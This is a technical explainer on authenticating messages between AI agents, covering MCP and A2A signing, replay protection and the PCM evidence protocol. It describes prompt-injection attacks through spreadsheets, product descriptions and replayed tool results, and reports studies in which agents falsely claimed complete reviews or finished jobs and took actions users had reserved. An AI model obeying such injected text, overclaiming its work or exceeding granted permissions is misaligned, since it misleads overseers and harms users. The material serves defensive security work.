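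The signature shows that a user recently sent a message, not that the user wanted a particular tool call. If an employee asks the agent to process a ticket and the spreadsheet contains hostile instructions, the resulting calls count as the employee's. Kodathala acknowledges that only the policy then limits them. The gateway also can check only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own shell and file tools, the models used those tools and never sent calls through the gateway.

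aiAuthZ's use of HMAC also limits what it can prove. HMAC requires the gateway to hold a copy of every user's key, so the gateway could produce a valid tag for any user. Its records are good evidence within a company that trusts the gateway, but an outside auditor would have to trust it too.

### What MCP and A2A sign

The two main protocols for agents leave most of this work to others. According to Sharif, who is promoting an alternative, MCP doesn't sign its messages or the tool descriptions that servers send. Its optional authorisation system establishes that a client may connect to a server, but the token isn't tied to the request's contents, so a gateway that ends the TLS connection could change the arguments without invalidating it. Sharif also cites a survey of 518 MCP servers in which 41% required no authentication at all.

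His proposal, MCPS, adds a signature to each MCP message. The sender puts the whole original message, including the tool's name and arguments, in canonical form and computes its SHA-256 digest. It then signs the digest together with a nonce, the time and the identifier of its "passport", a document that links the sender's public key to its name. MCPS signs with ECDSA, which, like Ed25519, lets anyone with the public key check a signature.

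Each passport is tied to one server address, and a server must reject a passport issued for a different address. This check takes the place of including the recipient's address among the signed values. Implementations can also sign a value taken from the current TLS connection, which stops an attacker from relaying a message over a different one. That option wouldn't work through a broker that terminates the connection, because the sender and the recipient would have values from separate connections.

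MCPS also lets authors sign their tool definitions. The signature covers the plain-language description as well as the list of arguments, because attackers mostly hide instructions for the model in the description. The client stores the digest of each definition and can warn the user if the definition changes.

Older software ignores the extra field that holds the signature, which makes MCPS easy to introduce but also creates a weakness. An attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to delete it, making the message look as if it came from an older program. A server is protected only if it sets a minimum level of trust and rejects all messages below it, including unsigned ones. Sharif published the first version in March 2026 and the second in August. Both are internet drafts, which expire after six months and which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes as works in progress.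 Developers therefore can't yet assume that other companies' software will support MCPS.

A2A goes further than MCP, but only for agent cards. According to Chen and colleagues, the protocol allows signatures on cards but defines no integrity fields for messages, their parts or the artifacts that agents return. *Card Signing*, a guide for developers using the AG2 agent framework, warns that a tampered card can send a client to another host or drop the requirement to log in. TLS protects the card only while the client downloads it, but a client can still check the signature after the card has passed through a cache or a public directory.

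In Ghumare's example, the signature on a card comes with the web address of the public key used to check it. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one and give the address of their own key, so the client has to know in advance which keys or addresses to accept. The signature also gives no protection unless the client checks it, and AG2 leaves both signing and checking off by default.

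A2A depends on the security of the connection for everything else. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists relying on standard web security among its goals, and *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide for companies, requires HTTPS in production and tells clients to check the server's certificate. This is adequate for two agents that connect directly, but not for messages that pass through a broker.

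A 2026 draft at the IETF would fill the gap with an extension to A2A. The extension would add end-to-end encryption, so a broker couldn't read the messages either, and tie each message to the identity of the agent that sent it. Receivers would have to reject replayed messages and check each message's purpose. Until agents commonly support something like this, a company that sends refund requests over A2A through a broker has to put its own signature inside the message. The orchestrator and the payments component also have to agree between themselves on the fields and the canonical form.

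## Timestamps, nonces and replayed messages

Suppose a finance manager approves a $40 refund on ticket 8841, and the orchestrator signs the approval and sends it to the payments component. Anyone who can copy the message, such as an attacker who controls the broker, can send it again. The copy has the same bytes, so its signature is valid, and the payments component pays another $40. The attacker doesn't need a key or any understanding of the message.

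Security engineers call this a replay. The copy has integrity and a genuine origin, but it lacks freshness. A message is fresh if its sender made it recently and the receiver hasn't already acted on it. A signature can't establish either, because checking it gives the same result every time. To check freshness, the receiver needs a clock, a record of earlier messages, or a question of its own for the sender to answer.

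### Four ways to recognise an old message

The orchestrator can sign a timestamp along with the request. The payments component refuses the request if the timestamp differs from its own clock by more than a set amount, called the freshness window. The component doesn't have to store anything about past requests, but it accepts any number of copies of a request until the window ends.

With nonces, the payments component keeps a list of every nonce it has accepted and refuses any message that reuses one. This works without a clock, but the list keeps growing, because deleting a nonce lets its message be replayed.

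A counter replaces the list with one number. The orchestrator numbers its requests, and the payments component refuses any number that isn't higher than the last. But if request 8 arrives before request 7, the payments component refuses request 7 even though it is genuine. Blockchains use counters, confusingly called nonces, to order each account's transactions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that when an agent, a human operator and an automated script share an account, their numbers can collide even without an attack. It recommends that one component assign all the numbers.

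In challenge-response, the payments component first sends the orchestrator a random value, the challenge, which the orchestrator includes in its signed request. A replayed message contains an old challenge, so the payments component rejects it. *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* (Davis and Geer, 1995) points out that this method always takes at least one more message than a timestamp. The sender also has to be online to answer the challenge.

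| Method | What the receiver remembers | What it assumes about clocks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Nothing | The two clocks roughly agree | Accepts copies inside the window |
| Nonce | Every nonce it has accepted | Nothing | The list never stops growing |
| Counter | One number per sender | Nothing | Refuses messages that arrive out of order |
| Challenge-response | Each challenge until the answer comes | Nothing | Needs an extra message and a sender who is online |
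| Timestamp and nonce | Nonces of recent messages | The two clocks roughly agree | Refuses genuine messages that arrive late |

Agent protocols often combine timestamps with nonces. The receiver rejects messages with timestamps outside an allowed time window, so it can delete old nonces. It uses the nonces it keeps to reject copies that arrive within the window.

### From computer mail to robot soccer

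Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, designed protocols for networks where an intruder could copy, change and replay any message. They used challenge-response for live connections, because timestamps would have required a reliable clock for the whole network. Challenge-response doesn't suit mail, because the sender may no longer be connected when a message arrives, so they proposed that each recipient keep a register of senders and timestamps. The recipient would refuse any item that was already on the register or older than an interval T, and would discard entries older than T.

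Their protocol for live connections let an attacker reuse a stolen key. It gave two computers a temporary key, which the first computer passed to the second in an encrypted message. The second computer then sent a challenge that only a holder of the key could answer. Neither step showed that the key was new, so an attacker who had stolen an old key could replay the message that delivered it and answer the challenge. Denning and Sacco's *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981) showed that timestamps prevent this and make the two-step handshake of challenge and answer unnecessary.

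In the mid-1980s, MIT built timestamps into Kerberos, a network login system that tolerates clock errors of up to five minutes. Davis and Geer explain that a server can't tell a replayed message from one sent by a machine with a slow clock, so a wider tolerance gives attackers more time to replay messages. Kerberos servers therefore keep a replay cache, a list of recently received timestamps.

*Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes the use of timestamps in simulated robot soccer, where both teams share one channel and can repeat each other's messages. Each player sent a number computed from its shirt number and the time, using a rule the team had agreed on before the game. Teammates ignored any message more than a second old. In a five-minute test game, the opponents repeated 73 old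 messages, and every player that heard one ignored it. The players also ignored one genuine message because the sender's clock had drifted by more than a second.

An opponent who worked out the team's rule could have forged messages, which a modern authentication tag would prevent. The players also kept no list of messages they had already received, so they would have accepted a copy sent within the same second. Stone and Veloso weren't worried, because information that recent would probably still be correct. But a second copy of a refund request does harm however quickly it arrives.

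### The replay check in Proof-Carrying Messages

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives an unusually complete set of replay rules for Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their claims. The agents hold no keys. A separate service, the signer, adds a timestamp and a nonce to each message and signs it.

For each sender, the receiver keeps a list of nonces with their timestamps, and a time called the floor. It also records `started`, the time at which it created this memory. It first checks the signature and confirms that it is the intended recipient, so forged or misdirected messages can't fill the list. Then it goes through these steps:

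1. It refuses the message if the timestamp doesn't name a real time, for example because the month is 13.
2. It refuses the message if the timestamp differs from its own clock by more than 300 seconds in either direction, or is earlier than `started`.
3. It refuses the message if the timestamp is at or before the sender's floor.
4. It refuses the message if the nonce is on the sender's list.
5. Otherwise it adds the nonce and timestamp to the end of the list.
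6. It deletes entries from the front of the list while their timestamps are more than 300 seconds old.
7. If the list still holds more than 4,096 entries, it deletes the earliest arrivals and raises the floor to the latest timestamp among them.

The receiver skips steps 5 to 7 if the request doesn't fit the agreed format, because the same message may be acceptable once the receiver has the right version of that format.

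The floor limits the memory that a busy sender can use. A sender reaches 4,096 entries in 300 seconds at about 14 messages a second. The receiver then has to discard nonces whose messages are still inside the window, but the floor still makes it reject those messages. It may also reject a genuine message that the network delayed, but running out of memory never makes it accept a copy. Each sender has its own floor, so a flood from one doesn't affect the others. PCM identifies a sender by its name together with the signer's key, because two signers may use the same name for different agents.

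Suppose the signer stamps a refund request with the time 12:10:00, and the payments component created its memory that morning. The table shows what happens to the request and three copies of it. The restart is a separate case from the copy at 12:15:01.

| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery at 12:10:01 | Accepted | The request passes every check, and its nonce goes on the list |
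| Copy at 12:12:00 | Refused | The timestamp is only 120 seconds old, but the nonce is on the list |
| Copy at 12:15:01 | Refused | The timestamp is 301 seconds old |
| Restart with an empty memory at 12:13:00, copy at 12:13:30 | Refused | The timestamp is earlier than `started`, now 12:13:00 |

Without `started`, the last copy would have succeeded, since it was only 210 seconds old and the restart had erased its nonce. The rule also blocks any genuine request that was in transit during the restart, and the sender has to obtain a new one. Under the blunter rule in *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), a server that loses its replay cache must refuse all requests until the permitted clock error, typically five minutes, has passed.

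### How long to keep a nonce

The receiver has to store a nonce for as long as it would accept the timestamp that came with it, which can be longer than the window. Suppose the window is 300 seconds either way, and a sender with a fast clock stamps a message 12:05:00 that arrives at 12:00:00. The receiver accepts it because the difference is exactly 300 seconds. If the receiver deletes the nonce 300 seconds after arrival, at 12:05:00, an attacker can send a copy at 12:06:00. The receiver accepts the copy because the timestamp is only 60 seconds old and the nonce is no longer stored.

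The timestamp remains acceptable until 12:10:00, so the receiver must keep the nonce for 600 seconds. More generally, a receiver that accepts timestamps up to *p* seconds old and *f* seconds ahead must keep each nonce for up to *p* + *f* seconds after arrival. PCM meets this requirement because it measures an entry's age from its timestamp, not its arrival, so in this example it would keep the nonce until 12:10:00.

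INK's *Replay Protection*, part of a protocol for messages between agents, allows timestamps up to five minutes old but only 30 seconds ahead. A message stamped 30 seconds ahead can therefore be accepted for 330 seconds, so INK needs to keep nonces for that long, and it keeps them for ten minutes. A small allowance for fast clocks is usually better, since a well-run machine's clock should rarely be minutes ahead.

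Microsoft's *agentmesh*, a library that signs MCP messages, counts a nonce's lifetime from its arrival. Developers set the lifetime and the timestamp window separately, and the code checks only that neither is zero, so they can easily choose a lifetime that is too short. The library's own tests use a window of 60 seconds and a lifetime of 120. Even these settings leave a one-second gap, because if a timestamp is 60 seconds ahead when the message arrives, its nonce expires in the same second that the timestamp becomes 60 seconds old, and the code still accepts that age. A slightly longer lifetime would close the gap.

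Fast clocks also weaken the restart rules. If the payments component receives the message stamped 12:05:00 at 12:00:00, accepts it, and restarts at 12:01:00, a copy passes because its timestamp is later than `started`. Ghosh's proof that a receiver accepts each message at most once rules this case out by assuming that no timestamp is ahead of the receiver's clock. The five-minute pause in Kerberos has a similar gap. A server that restarts at 12:01:00 and resumes at 12:06:00 would still accept the timestamp. A receiver could close both gaps by refusing every timestamp earlier than the restart plus *f*. With INK's allowance, it would refuse only 30 seconds of genuine requests.

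### Wrong and manipulated clocks

An attacker who can set back the payments component's clock can make yesterday's requests look recent enough to accept, and the component has probably deleted the nonces that would identify them as replays. Neuman therefore requires that any protocol for synchronising clocks be secure against attackers on the network. Intruders can also reset their own clocks to keep using expired credentials, which is partly why Kerberos limits clock differences, according to MIT's *Clock Skew*.

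The hardest case is a computer that has just started. Davis and Geer describe a computer that restarts after a power failure with an unreliable clock. An attacker who replays the previous day's traffic can trick it into using an old, stolen key. Asking a time service doesn't immediately help, because the computer needs fresh credentials to check that the answer is genuine, and it can't tell whether credentials are fresh without knowing the time.

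Davis and Geer break this circle with a single challenge. The computer sends a nonce to the Kerberos server, which returns the nonce in encrypted form along with new credentials that include their creation time. Only a fresh reply can contain that nonce, so the computer can set its clock from the reply and rely on timestamps afterwards. The payments component could do the same, and shouldn't pay refunds until it has finished.

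### Several receivers

If the company runs two copies of the payments component with separate lists, an attacker can send the original request to one and the duplicate to the other. Neuman requires servers that share an identity to share a replay cache, unless the application prevents replays in some other way.

The receivers also have to check the list and add the nonce in a single step. Otherwise, two duplicates that arrive at the same moment may both pass the check before the nonce is added. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, uses a shared store with an operation that adds a nonce only if it is absent, so only one of the two can succeed. The company then has to keep the store running, because a receiver that can't reach it should refuse requests.

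Ghosh's implementation keeps its memory in each process, so a company has to route all of a sender's messages to the same copy. This is simpler, but it creates a replay risk if that copy fails. A standby that started in the morning has an old `started` time and an empty list, so it would accept a replay of any message the failed copy received in the last five minutes. The standby should create a new memory when it takes over.

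### Retries that shouldn't pay twice

If the orchestrator sends a refund request and gets no answer, the request may never have arrived, or the payments component may have paid and the reply may have been lost. If the orchestrator resends the same message, the payments component may refuse it as a replay. If it signs a new message with a new nonce, the payments component accepts it and may pay again. The replay check works correctly in both cases, but it detects only repeated messages, and the company needs to prevent repeated refunds.

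The request therefore needs an operation identifier that stays the same each time the orchestrator retries the refund, while the nonce and timestamp change. Web developers call this an idempotency key. IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) says that a server should process the request normally the first time it receives a key. If the same key arrives after that request has finished, the server should return the original result without repeating the work. A server that expires keys must also publish its expiry rule. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) issued a new version of the document in October, but it is still a draft.

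Checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it may not prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and the request timed out. The agent listed the recent posts before trying again, but the first post appeared late, so the announcement went out twice. The agent reported the job as completed. In another test, the same model attached a key to the request, made from the product's name, the version and the site, which made its retry safe even though it hadn't checked for an earlier post.

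*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the identifier by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. This needs no record of earlier attempts, but a retry that falls in the next interval gets a new identifier and may repeat the action. Two separate refunds of $40 to the same customer in one interval could also get the same identifier, so the customer would receive only one. The support system would be safer if the orchestrator's ordinary code chose an identifier for each refund and saved it before the first attempt. The signature should cover the identifier, and the payments component should refuse a known identifier that arrives with a different amount or account.

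Some requests can be worded so that repeating them does no harm. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends instructions such as "set position to X" rather than "increase by X". For example, the orchestrator could send the payments component an instruction to bring the total refunded on ticket 8841 to $40. A second copy would change nothing, although an old copy could still interfere with a later correction.

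Attackers can replay answers as well as requests. *TRAP* (2026) tested agents that received old tool results as if they were new. Telling the agent that an authorisation had been withdrawn reduced the resulting errors but didn't eliminate them. Software outside the model eliminated them by giving each tool call an identifier and rejecting any result that didn't match the call in progress. This is a form of challenge-response, with the identifier as the challenge, so it needs no clock. A weaker check, which compared only the object each result was about, failed whenever the attacker replayed a result about the same object.

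### Queued work and slow approvals

Some genuine messages are older than five minutes when the receiver gets to them. A company might collect refunds during the day and pay them overnight, or the payments component might be down for an hour. Widening the window to a day would let these messages through, but the receiver would have to keep every nonce for at least a day.

The simplest solution is to keep unsigned work in the queue and have the orchestrator sign each request just before sending it. This requires the orchestrator to be running at that time and the queue to be safe from tampering. Alternatively, each task can carry its own deadline. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), every step of a task has a number, and an honest agent performs each step at most once. It keeps a record of the steps it has performed until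 the task's deadline, after which it rejects any copy as expired.

Kerberos uses postdated tickets for queued jobs. A ticket is a credential for using a service, and a postdated one cannot be used until the Kerberos server activates it at its start time. If someone reports the ticket stolen before then, the server does not activate it.

Human approvals raise the same problem, since a manager may approve a refund at 5 p.m. that the payments component can't process until 9 a.m. The approval and the request therefore need separate lifetimes. In PCM, a person can approve a signed grant that lasts up to 24 hours, and each request under it is a new message with a current timestamp. The receiver checks the request against its five-minute window and the grant against its own expiry time. But PCM has no way to cancel a grant, so a manager who notices a mistake has to wait for the grant to expire.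 Kodathala's gateway is stricter and allows tool calls only for a limited time after the user's last signed message, so a user who approves something too early has to send another message.

A long-lived approval can also authorise more than the manager intended. If a grant allows refunds of up to $200 on an order, an agent could send five requests for $200, each with its own nonce, and all five would pass the replay check. To limit the approval to one payment, the grant should specify the operation identifier, and the payments component should make only one payment per identifier.

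### Who sets the time

The window doesn't protect against an attacker who can choose the timestamp. Someone who controls the orchestrator's signing code for one minute could sign refund requests dated next week and send each one when its timestamp becomes valid. PCM's signer prevents this by setting the time and the nonce itself and refusing any message that already contains them. Challenge-response would also prevent it, because the attacker can't know next week's challenges.

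Timestamps also serve as evidence. An auditor who examines a refund a year later needs to know when the orchestrator signed the request, for example to check whether the manager's approval was still valid at that time. PCM compares a grant's expiry with the request's timestamp, not the current time, so an audit gives the same answer whenever it takes place. Because an old request would otherwise look permanently authorised, a receiver that intends to act on a message, unlike an auditor, can't skip the replay check.

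Needham and Schroeder noted that signed texts have to include the time of signing because keys change. If the company replaces a stolen key, the auditor has to know which signatures came before the theft. But a thief with the old key can backdate a forged request to before the theft, so the time is better evidence if it comes from a party other than the sender. The payments component can record when each request arrived. PCM's signer puts its own time on every record it adds to its log, so an agent can't backdate its actions, although anyone who stole the signer's key could put any date on new messages.

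Changes to a log also have to be detectable. In Kodathala's gateway, each record depends on a hash of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the database could rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless the company had stored a recent hash elsewhere. The chain fixes the order of the records but doesn't prove their times, which would all be wrong if the gateway's clock was an hour slow.

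## Why a validly signed message can still be wrong

Suppose a refund request reaches the payments component with a valid signature, a current timestamp and a new nonce. The component knows that the request isn't a replay, but it still has four questions:

- Who sent this?
- Has anybody altered it?
- Is it true?
- Was the sender entitled to ask?

A valid signature shows only that a message was signed with the sender's key and hasn't been changed since. If a hostile spreadsheet causes the orchestrator's model to produce a false claim that the company owes a customer $400, the orchestrator's code signs a request for that amount as usual. The signature is valid because nobody has stolen the key or altered the message, but the amount is still wrong.

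A component's right to request an action is also separate from whether its claims are true. If a manager approves refunds of up to $200, the orchestrator is entitled to request $180, even if the company overcharged the customer by only $40. The executor might correctly report that the company owes $40 and still have no right to request a refund.

### False reports without an attacker

Agents often make false statements even when nobody has deceived them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 recent models by having them review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a complete one, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention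 the gap. A model judged the wording of the reports, but software worked out from the transcripts which files the agents had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the recorded state of the systems they had worked on. It found that false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration, so easier tasks may not be safer.

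Other agents are unlikely to catch these errors. In tests reported in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents occasionally repeated a calculation but never checked another agent's statements about the state of the environment. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the whole group believed it and stopped trying. A signature on that report would only have shown which agent sent it.

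### What signing adds to checking

In the experiment where a relay altered an orchestrator's list of requirements, Chen and colleagues also tested how much a signature helps when the false information comes from a source other than the relay.

Each task was a fictional company request with three settings to decide. In one task, the settings concerned administrator rights, a security review and a supplier's network access. The request contained two mandatory rules, some preferences that conflicted with them and a withdrawn rule. Only the orchestrator read the request, and it wrote a handoff for two workers, which proposed values for different settings, and for a merger, which made the final decision. Chen and colleagues called a decision unsafe if it took effect and broke a mandatory rule in the original request.

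The researchers compared six kinds of handoff. Two of them, free text and structured JSON, had no check on the decision. In a third, another model compared the decision with the JSON. The other three used a list that gave each rule as an exact quotation from the request and as a formula that ordinary code could evaluate. One list was unsigned, one was signed, and one was signed and contained the correct rules, which the researchers supplied. If a check failed, the merger had one chance to correct its decision before the system refused to act.

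The table gives the percentage of unsafe decisions with Qwen3-8B, a small model, over 48 tasks per cell. In the last two columns, a false tool result indicated to a worker that the requester had changed a rule, or to the merger that the rule was only advisory.

| Handoff | No attack | Altered in transit | Worker misled | Merger misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
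| JSON | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| JSON, checked by a model | 18.8 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6 | 0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed list with the correct rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three attacks, 100 of 144 attacked runs (69.4%) ended in an unsafe decision with JSON, 51 with the unsigned list and 13 (9.0%) with the signed list. Checking decisions in code therefore prevented 49 unsafe decisions, and signing prevented another 38, less than half of the total improvement. All 38 were cases of tampering in transit. When the attacker misled a worker or the merger instead, the signed and unsigned lists did equally well.

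Despite the zero for tampering, the signed system refused to act in 97.9% of those runs and never reached a correct decision. That is a good outcome for refunds if an employee deals with the refusals, but an attacker who can alter every message can still stop every refund.

The checks in code also worked mainly by refusing. Without an attack, JSON and the signed list each led to correct decisions in 43.8% of runs, and the signed system refused in another 39.6%. Of 61 first decisions that broke a rule after an attacker had misled a worker or the merger, the code caught 78.7% and a model with the same information caught 59.0%. The code's misses came from mistakes in the list, and with the correct rules, no unsafe decisions remained.

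Models that make fewer mistakes gain less from the checks. In runs without an attack, JSON led to unsafe decisions only 2.8% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and 8.3% with gemma-4-12b. The signed list did worse, at 11.1% and 16.7%, though the researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance. With gpt-oss-20b, the code enforced rules that the orchestrator had misread. Signing still prevented every unsafe decision when messages were tampered with in transit. The researchers didn't test any flagship models. Real company rules are also often too vague to write as formulas.

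### Injection before signing

The orchestrator turns the request into a list before anything is signed, so Chen and colleagues attacked that step too. They added one line to the text the orchestrator read. The line either withdrew a rule, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

The software dropped any listed rule that didn't quote the request exactly, but this didn't stop the attack because the attacker's line was now part of the request. In these runs, every unsafe decision made with a signed list came from a list that the injected line had corrupted before signing, so the signature was still valid.

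The researchers then designed checks for ordinary code to carry out just before signing. The code looks for sentences with words such as "must" or "never" and refuses to sign if the list doesn't properly cover one of them. It also refuses if the list presents a preference as mandatory. The researchers applied these checks to the recorded runs:

| Signed list | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
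|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions, no attack | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe decisions, injected line | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe decisions, injected line and new checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest requests the new checks refused | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Change in correct decisions on honest requests | −8.3 points | −2.8 points | 0 |

With Qwen3-8B, the checks refused 22 honest requests, but without them only four of those requests would have gone through correctly. Seven would have led to unsafe decisions, and 11 would have produced no decision.

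The zeros are a best case because the researchers took some of the words the code looks for from the three templates they used for the attacks, and they didn't test an attacker who rephrases the line to avoid those words. The code would also miss a rule that quotes the right sentence but puts a different permitted value in the formula.

Chen and colleagues recommend extracting rules only from authenticated users' text, or having the user confirm the list before the software signs it. Neither is enough for the support system, where an authenticated customer may be the attacker. The system's refund rules should come from the company's settings, which no ticket can change.

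### Evidence that the agent cannot write

PCM, the protocol whose replay checks the previous section described, tries to answer the questions of truth and entitlement as well. Ghosh gives the example of an agent that requests a $120 refund on order 81. The agent claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on the order and that the tests of the refund software passed. If the agent held its own key, it could sign both claims whether or not they were true. In PCM, it has to attach records that it couldn't have written:

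1. Before each tool call, the agent's software asks the signer, a separate service, for a decision. The signer applies the company's policy, asks a named person if the policy requires it, and records the outcome.
2. For important calls, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
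3. The signer adds every record to a log that the agent can't write to. It combines the records' hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, and signs that hash.
4. The agent attaches the relevant records to its claim, together with the hashes that connect them to the signed one.
5. The receiver recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, without contacting the signer.

This arrangement of hashes, called a Merkle tree, keeps the evidence short. A record in a log of *n* records needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million records. In Ghosh's tests, a message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes and took about a millisecond to check.

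PCM supports four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. A claim is proven if a record from someone other than the agent shows what the claim states. It is unproven if the evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report. It fails if it is malformed, if its evidence doesn't pass the checks, or if the records don't support it. The receiver must reject a message with a failed claim and should treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word.

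Some true records are misleading. A test command can include an extra part that makes it report success even when the tests fail, so PCM accepts only simple commands that start a known testing program. Approvals can also mislead, because agents name their own tool calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved" and ask Alice to approve it. PCM therefore requires the records of what the agent asked to do, the question put to Alice and her answer. The receiver can also require that her approval covers the request in the message.

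Proof that an event happened doesn't prove that the job is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong branch and reported "Done". As a result, the change it had been asked to update stayed as it was. PCM could prove that the tests passed, but it has no claim type for whether the user got what they wanted.

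### Permissions that can only narrow

Agents can lose track of permissions without any attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user allowed some steps and reserved others, such as drafting a referral letter but not faxing it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents above the workers and 19.8% with three. As agents passed the task down, they kept the goal but often weakened or dropped the restriction. The deeper systems also had more agents and more handoffs, so the researchers don't attribute the increase to depth alone.

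PCM keeps permissions out of the agents' own wording. A chain of permissions starts with a grant, and the signer issues the first grant only after a named person has approved its exact terms. That person can't approve a grant for their own agent. An agent can pass on part of its grant, if the terms allow this, by asking the signer for a second one. The signer checks that every limit in the first grant has an equal or stricter limit on the same field in the second. If *C* is the first set of limits and *C′* the second, then

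```text
Sat(C′) ⊆ Sat(C)
```

where Sat(*C*) is the set of requests that satisfy every limit in *C*. Suppose Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81. A grant for up to $50 on order 81 is narrower, so the signer can issue it. A grant for up to $50 on any order isn't, because it drops the limit on the order. The receiver repeats these checks on the whole chain, which also protects it if a bug makes the signer issue a grant that is too wide.

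Permissions passed down a chain of agents can block useful work. Xu and colleagues tested a defence in which each agent passed on a policy that could only get narrower. It blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks required and cut completed tasks by up to 36.3 percentage points. Checking each action against the user's original request worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions in every configuration and cut completed tasks by only 1.6 points overall. PCM's grants resemble the narrowing policies, although limits on an amount or an order number may be easier to pass on accurately than a user's wishes for a whole task. Ghosh tested individual messages, so those results don't measure how much work narrow grants would block.

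### A benchmark of 712 false messages

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, in which software executed tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and recorded approvals. Of these, 712 were false or misused, for example because they cited another agent's records, claimed approvals nobody had given or repeated an old message.

Ghosh also modelled what a receiver could detect under other protocols, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In AP2, signed documents called mandates record what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

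| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in plain A2A | 712 |
| The sender's signature on a web request, with replay checks | 682 |
| The signature of PCM's signer, but no evidence | 643 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
| AP2 mandates, signed web requests and log receipts together | 365 |
| PCM's full checks | 10 |

Signatures alone did little to stop false messages because the lying agents could get them validly signed. PCM rejected 626 false messages, marked 76 as unproven, and accepted ten. All ten relied on outdated evidence. In five, the tests had passed but failed after a later change to the code. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

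The design of the comparison favours PCM. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie and modelled PCM's competitors from their specifications, without running their software. The lies concern the same four kinds of claim that PCM can check, and 450 of the lies are about tests, hosts or files, which payment mandates weren't meant to cover. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve PCM. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including some that used approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50. The final count is therefore weak evidence about how PCM handles kinds of lie that Ghosh didn't think of.

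Ghosh does report failures against targets set in advance. PCM was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" error, and PCM wrongly treated the error as a failure to reach the site. All 72 claims supported only by the agent's own report came out unproven, as the design requires, and this result depends less on the choice of lies.

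### Trust in the signer

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer and the executors that report to it. They belong to the system's trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the grants and the log, so anyone who steals it could forge a refund request, the manager's permission and the supporting records. Outside witnesses can also sign the log, which makes false records harder to insert, but they don't sign messages or grants.

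Trusting the signer is still better than trusting the agent, because the signer is a small service and doesn't follow instructions in spreadsheets. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a separately controlled environment.

### True but outdated facts

The agent chooses which records to attach, so it can leave out later ones that would change the recipient's conclusion. Ghosh plans to have the signer include in every message a reference to the agent's latest record. The agent would then have to attach every record from the event it cites through that latest one. This would reveal tests that failed after passing, but not changes made by other programs, and would add about one kilobyte per later record.

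Until then, a receiver can refuse evidence older than a set limit. That isn't enough for refunds, because an employee may have refunded the same charge by hand a minute ago. Just before it pays, the payments component should look up what the company has already refunded.

### Harmful requests within granted authority

A deceived agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, demonstrated this with AP2, where signatures cover the user's request, the shopping cart and the payment. They put three kinds of misleading text in the product descriptions, which a merchant writes and the shopping agent reads. The first told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and the second told it to alter the cart. The third gave false information but no instructions. For example, it stated that the cheaper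 of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one.

These attacks succeeded in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of attempts on the inexpensive Google models that AP2's sample agents use, or on their successors. Models can learn to ignore instructions in a product description, but they have to use its facts to choose a product. The false claim worked at least sometimes on all 17 Google models tested. On one of the two models tested from other companies, it succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts, so better training may help.

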